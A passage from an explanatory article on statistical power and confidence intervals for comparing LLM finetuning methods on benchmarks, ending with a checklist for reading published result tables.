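The true figures would be slightly higher, because the team has to estimate the variation between seeds from a few runs. The chosen design should still detect a 3-point gap on BigCodeBench. If the methods are equally good, it will also usually rule out a 3-point gap in either direction. But if scores on BigCodeBench vary between seeds by 2 points instead of 1, the detectable gap rises to 3.9 points, and the team would need about ten runs per method to detect a 3-point gap.

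Suppose that MMLU scores vary by 0.3 points between seeds and that the two methods' models disagree on 10% of questions. The standard error of the gap between the methods' scores is then about 0.33 points. If both methods cause equal forgetting, the team has a better than 80% chance of showing that their scores are within 1 point of each other.

The team can calculate the confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples both the training runs and the questions, or with a mixed model, which estimates several sources of variation together. NIST found that mixed models often estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques.

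The result would apply to one base model, one dataset and one LoRA rank. A claim about LoRA in general would need the same comparison with other base models and datasets.

### Reading a published table

Published tables rarely give readers all the information they need. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

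A reader can still check several things:

- **Size of the gap:** With one answer per question, a gap below about 8 points on HumanEval, 3 on BigCodeBench or 1 on MMLU is usually too small to show that one model is better.
- **Training runs:** If each method has only one run, even a significant gap may come from the seed.
- **Source of the scores:** Scores copied from another paper may come from a different harness or prompt.
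- **Starting point:** Models finetuned from different base models can't show which finetuning method is better.
- **Tuning:** Each method should have its own learning rate, chosen with the same number of tries and without using the test.
- **Leaks:** If the datasets differ, the researchers should have searched them for reworded test problems as well as exact copies.
- **Forgetting:** An unchanged score is good evidence only if the confidence interval rules out a loss that matters.
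- **Other evidence:** A small gain is more credible if it also appears on other tests and base models, and if the paper reports the tests where it didn't appear.
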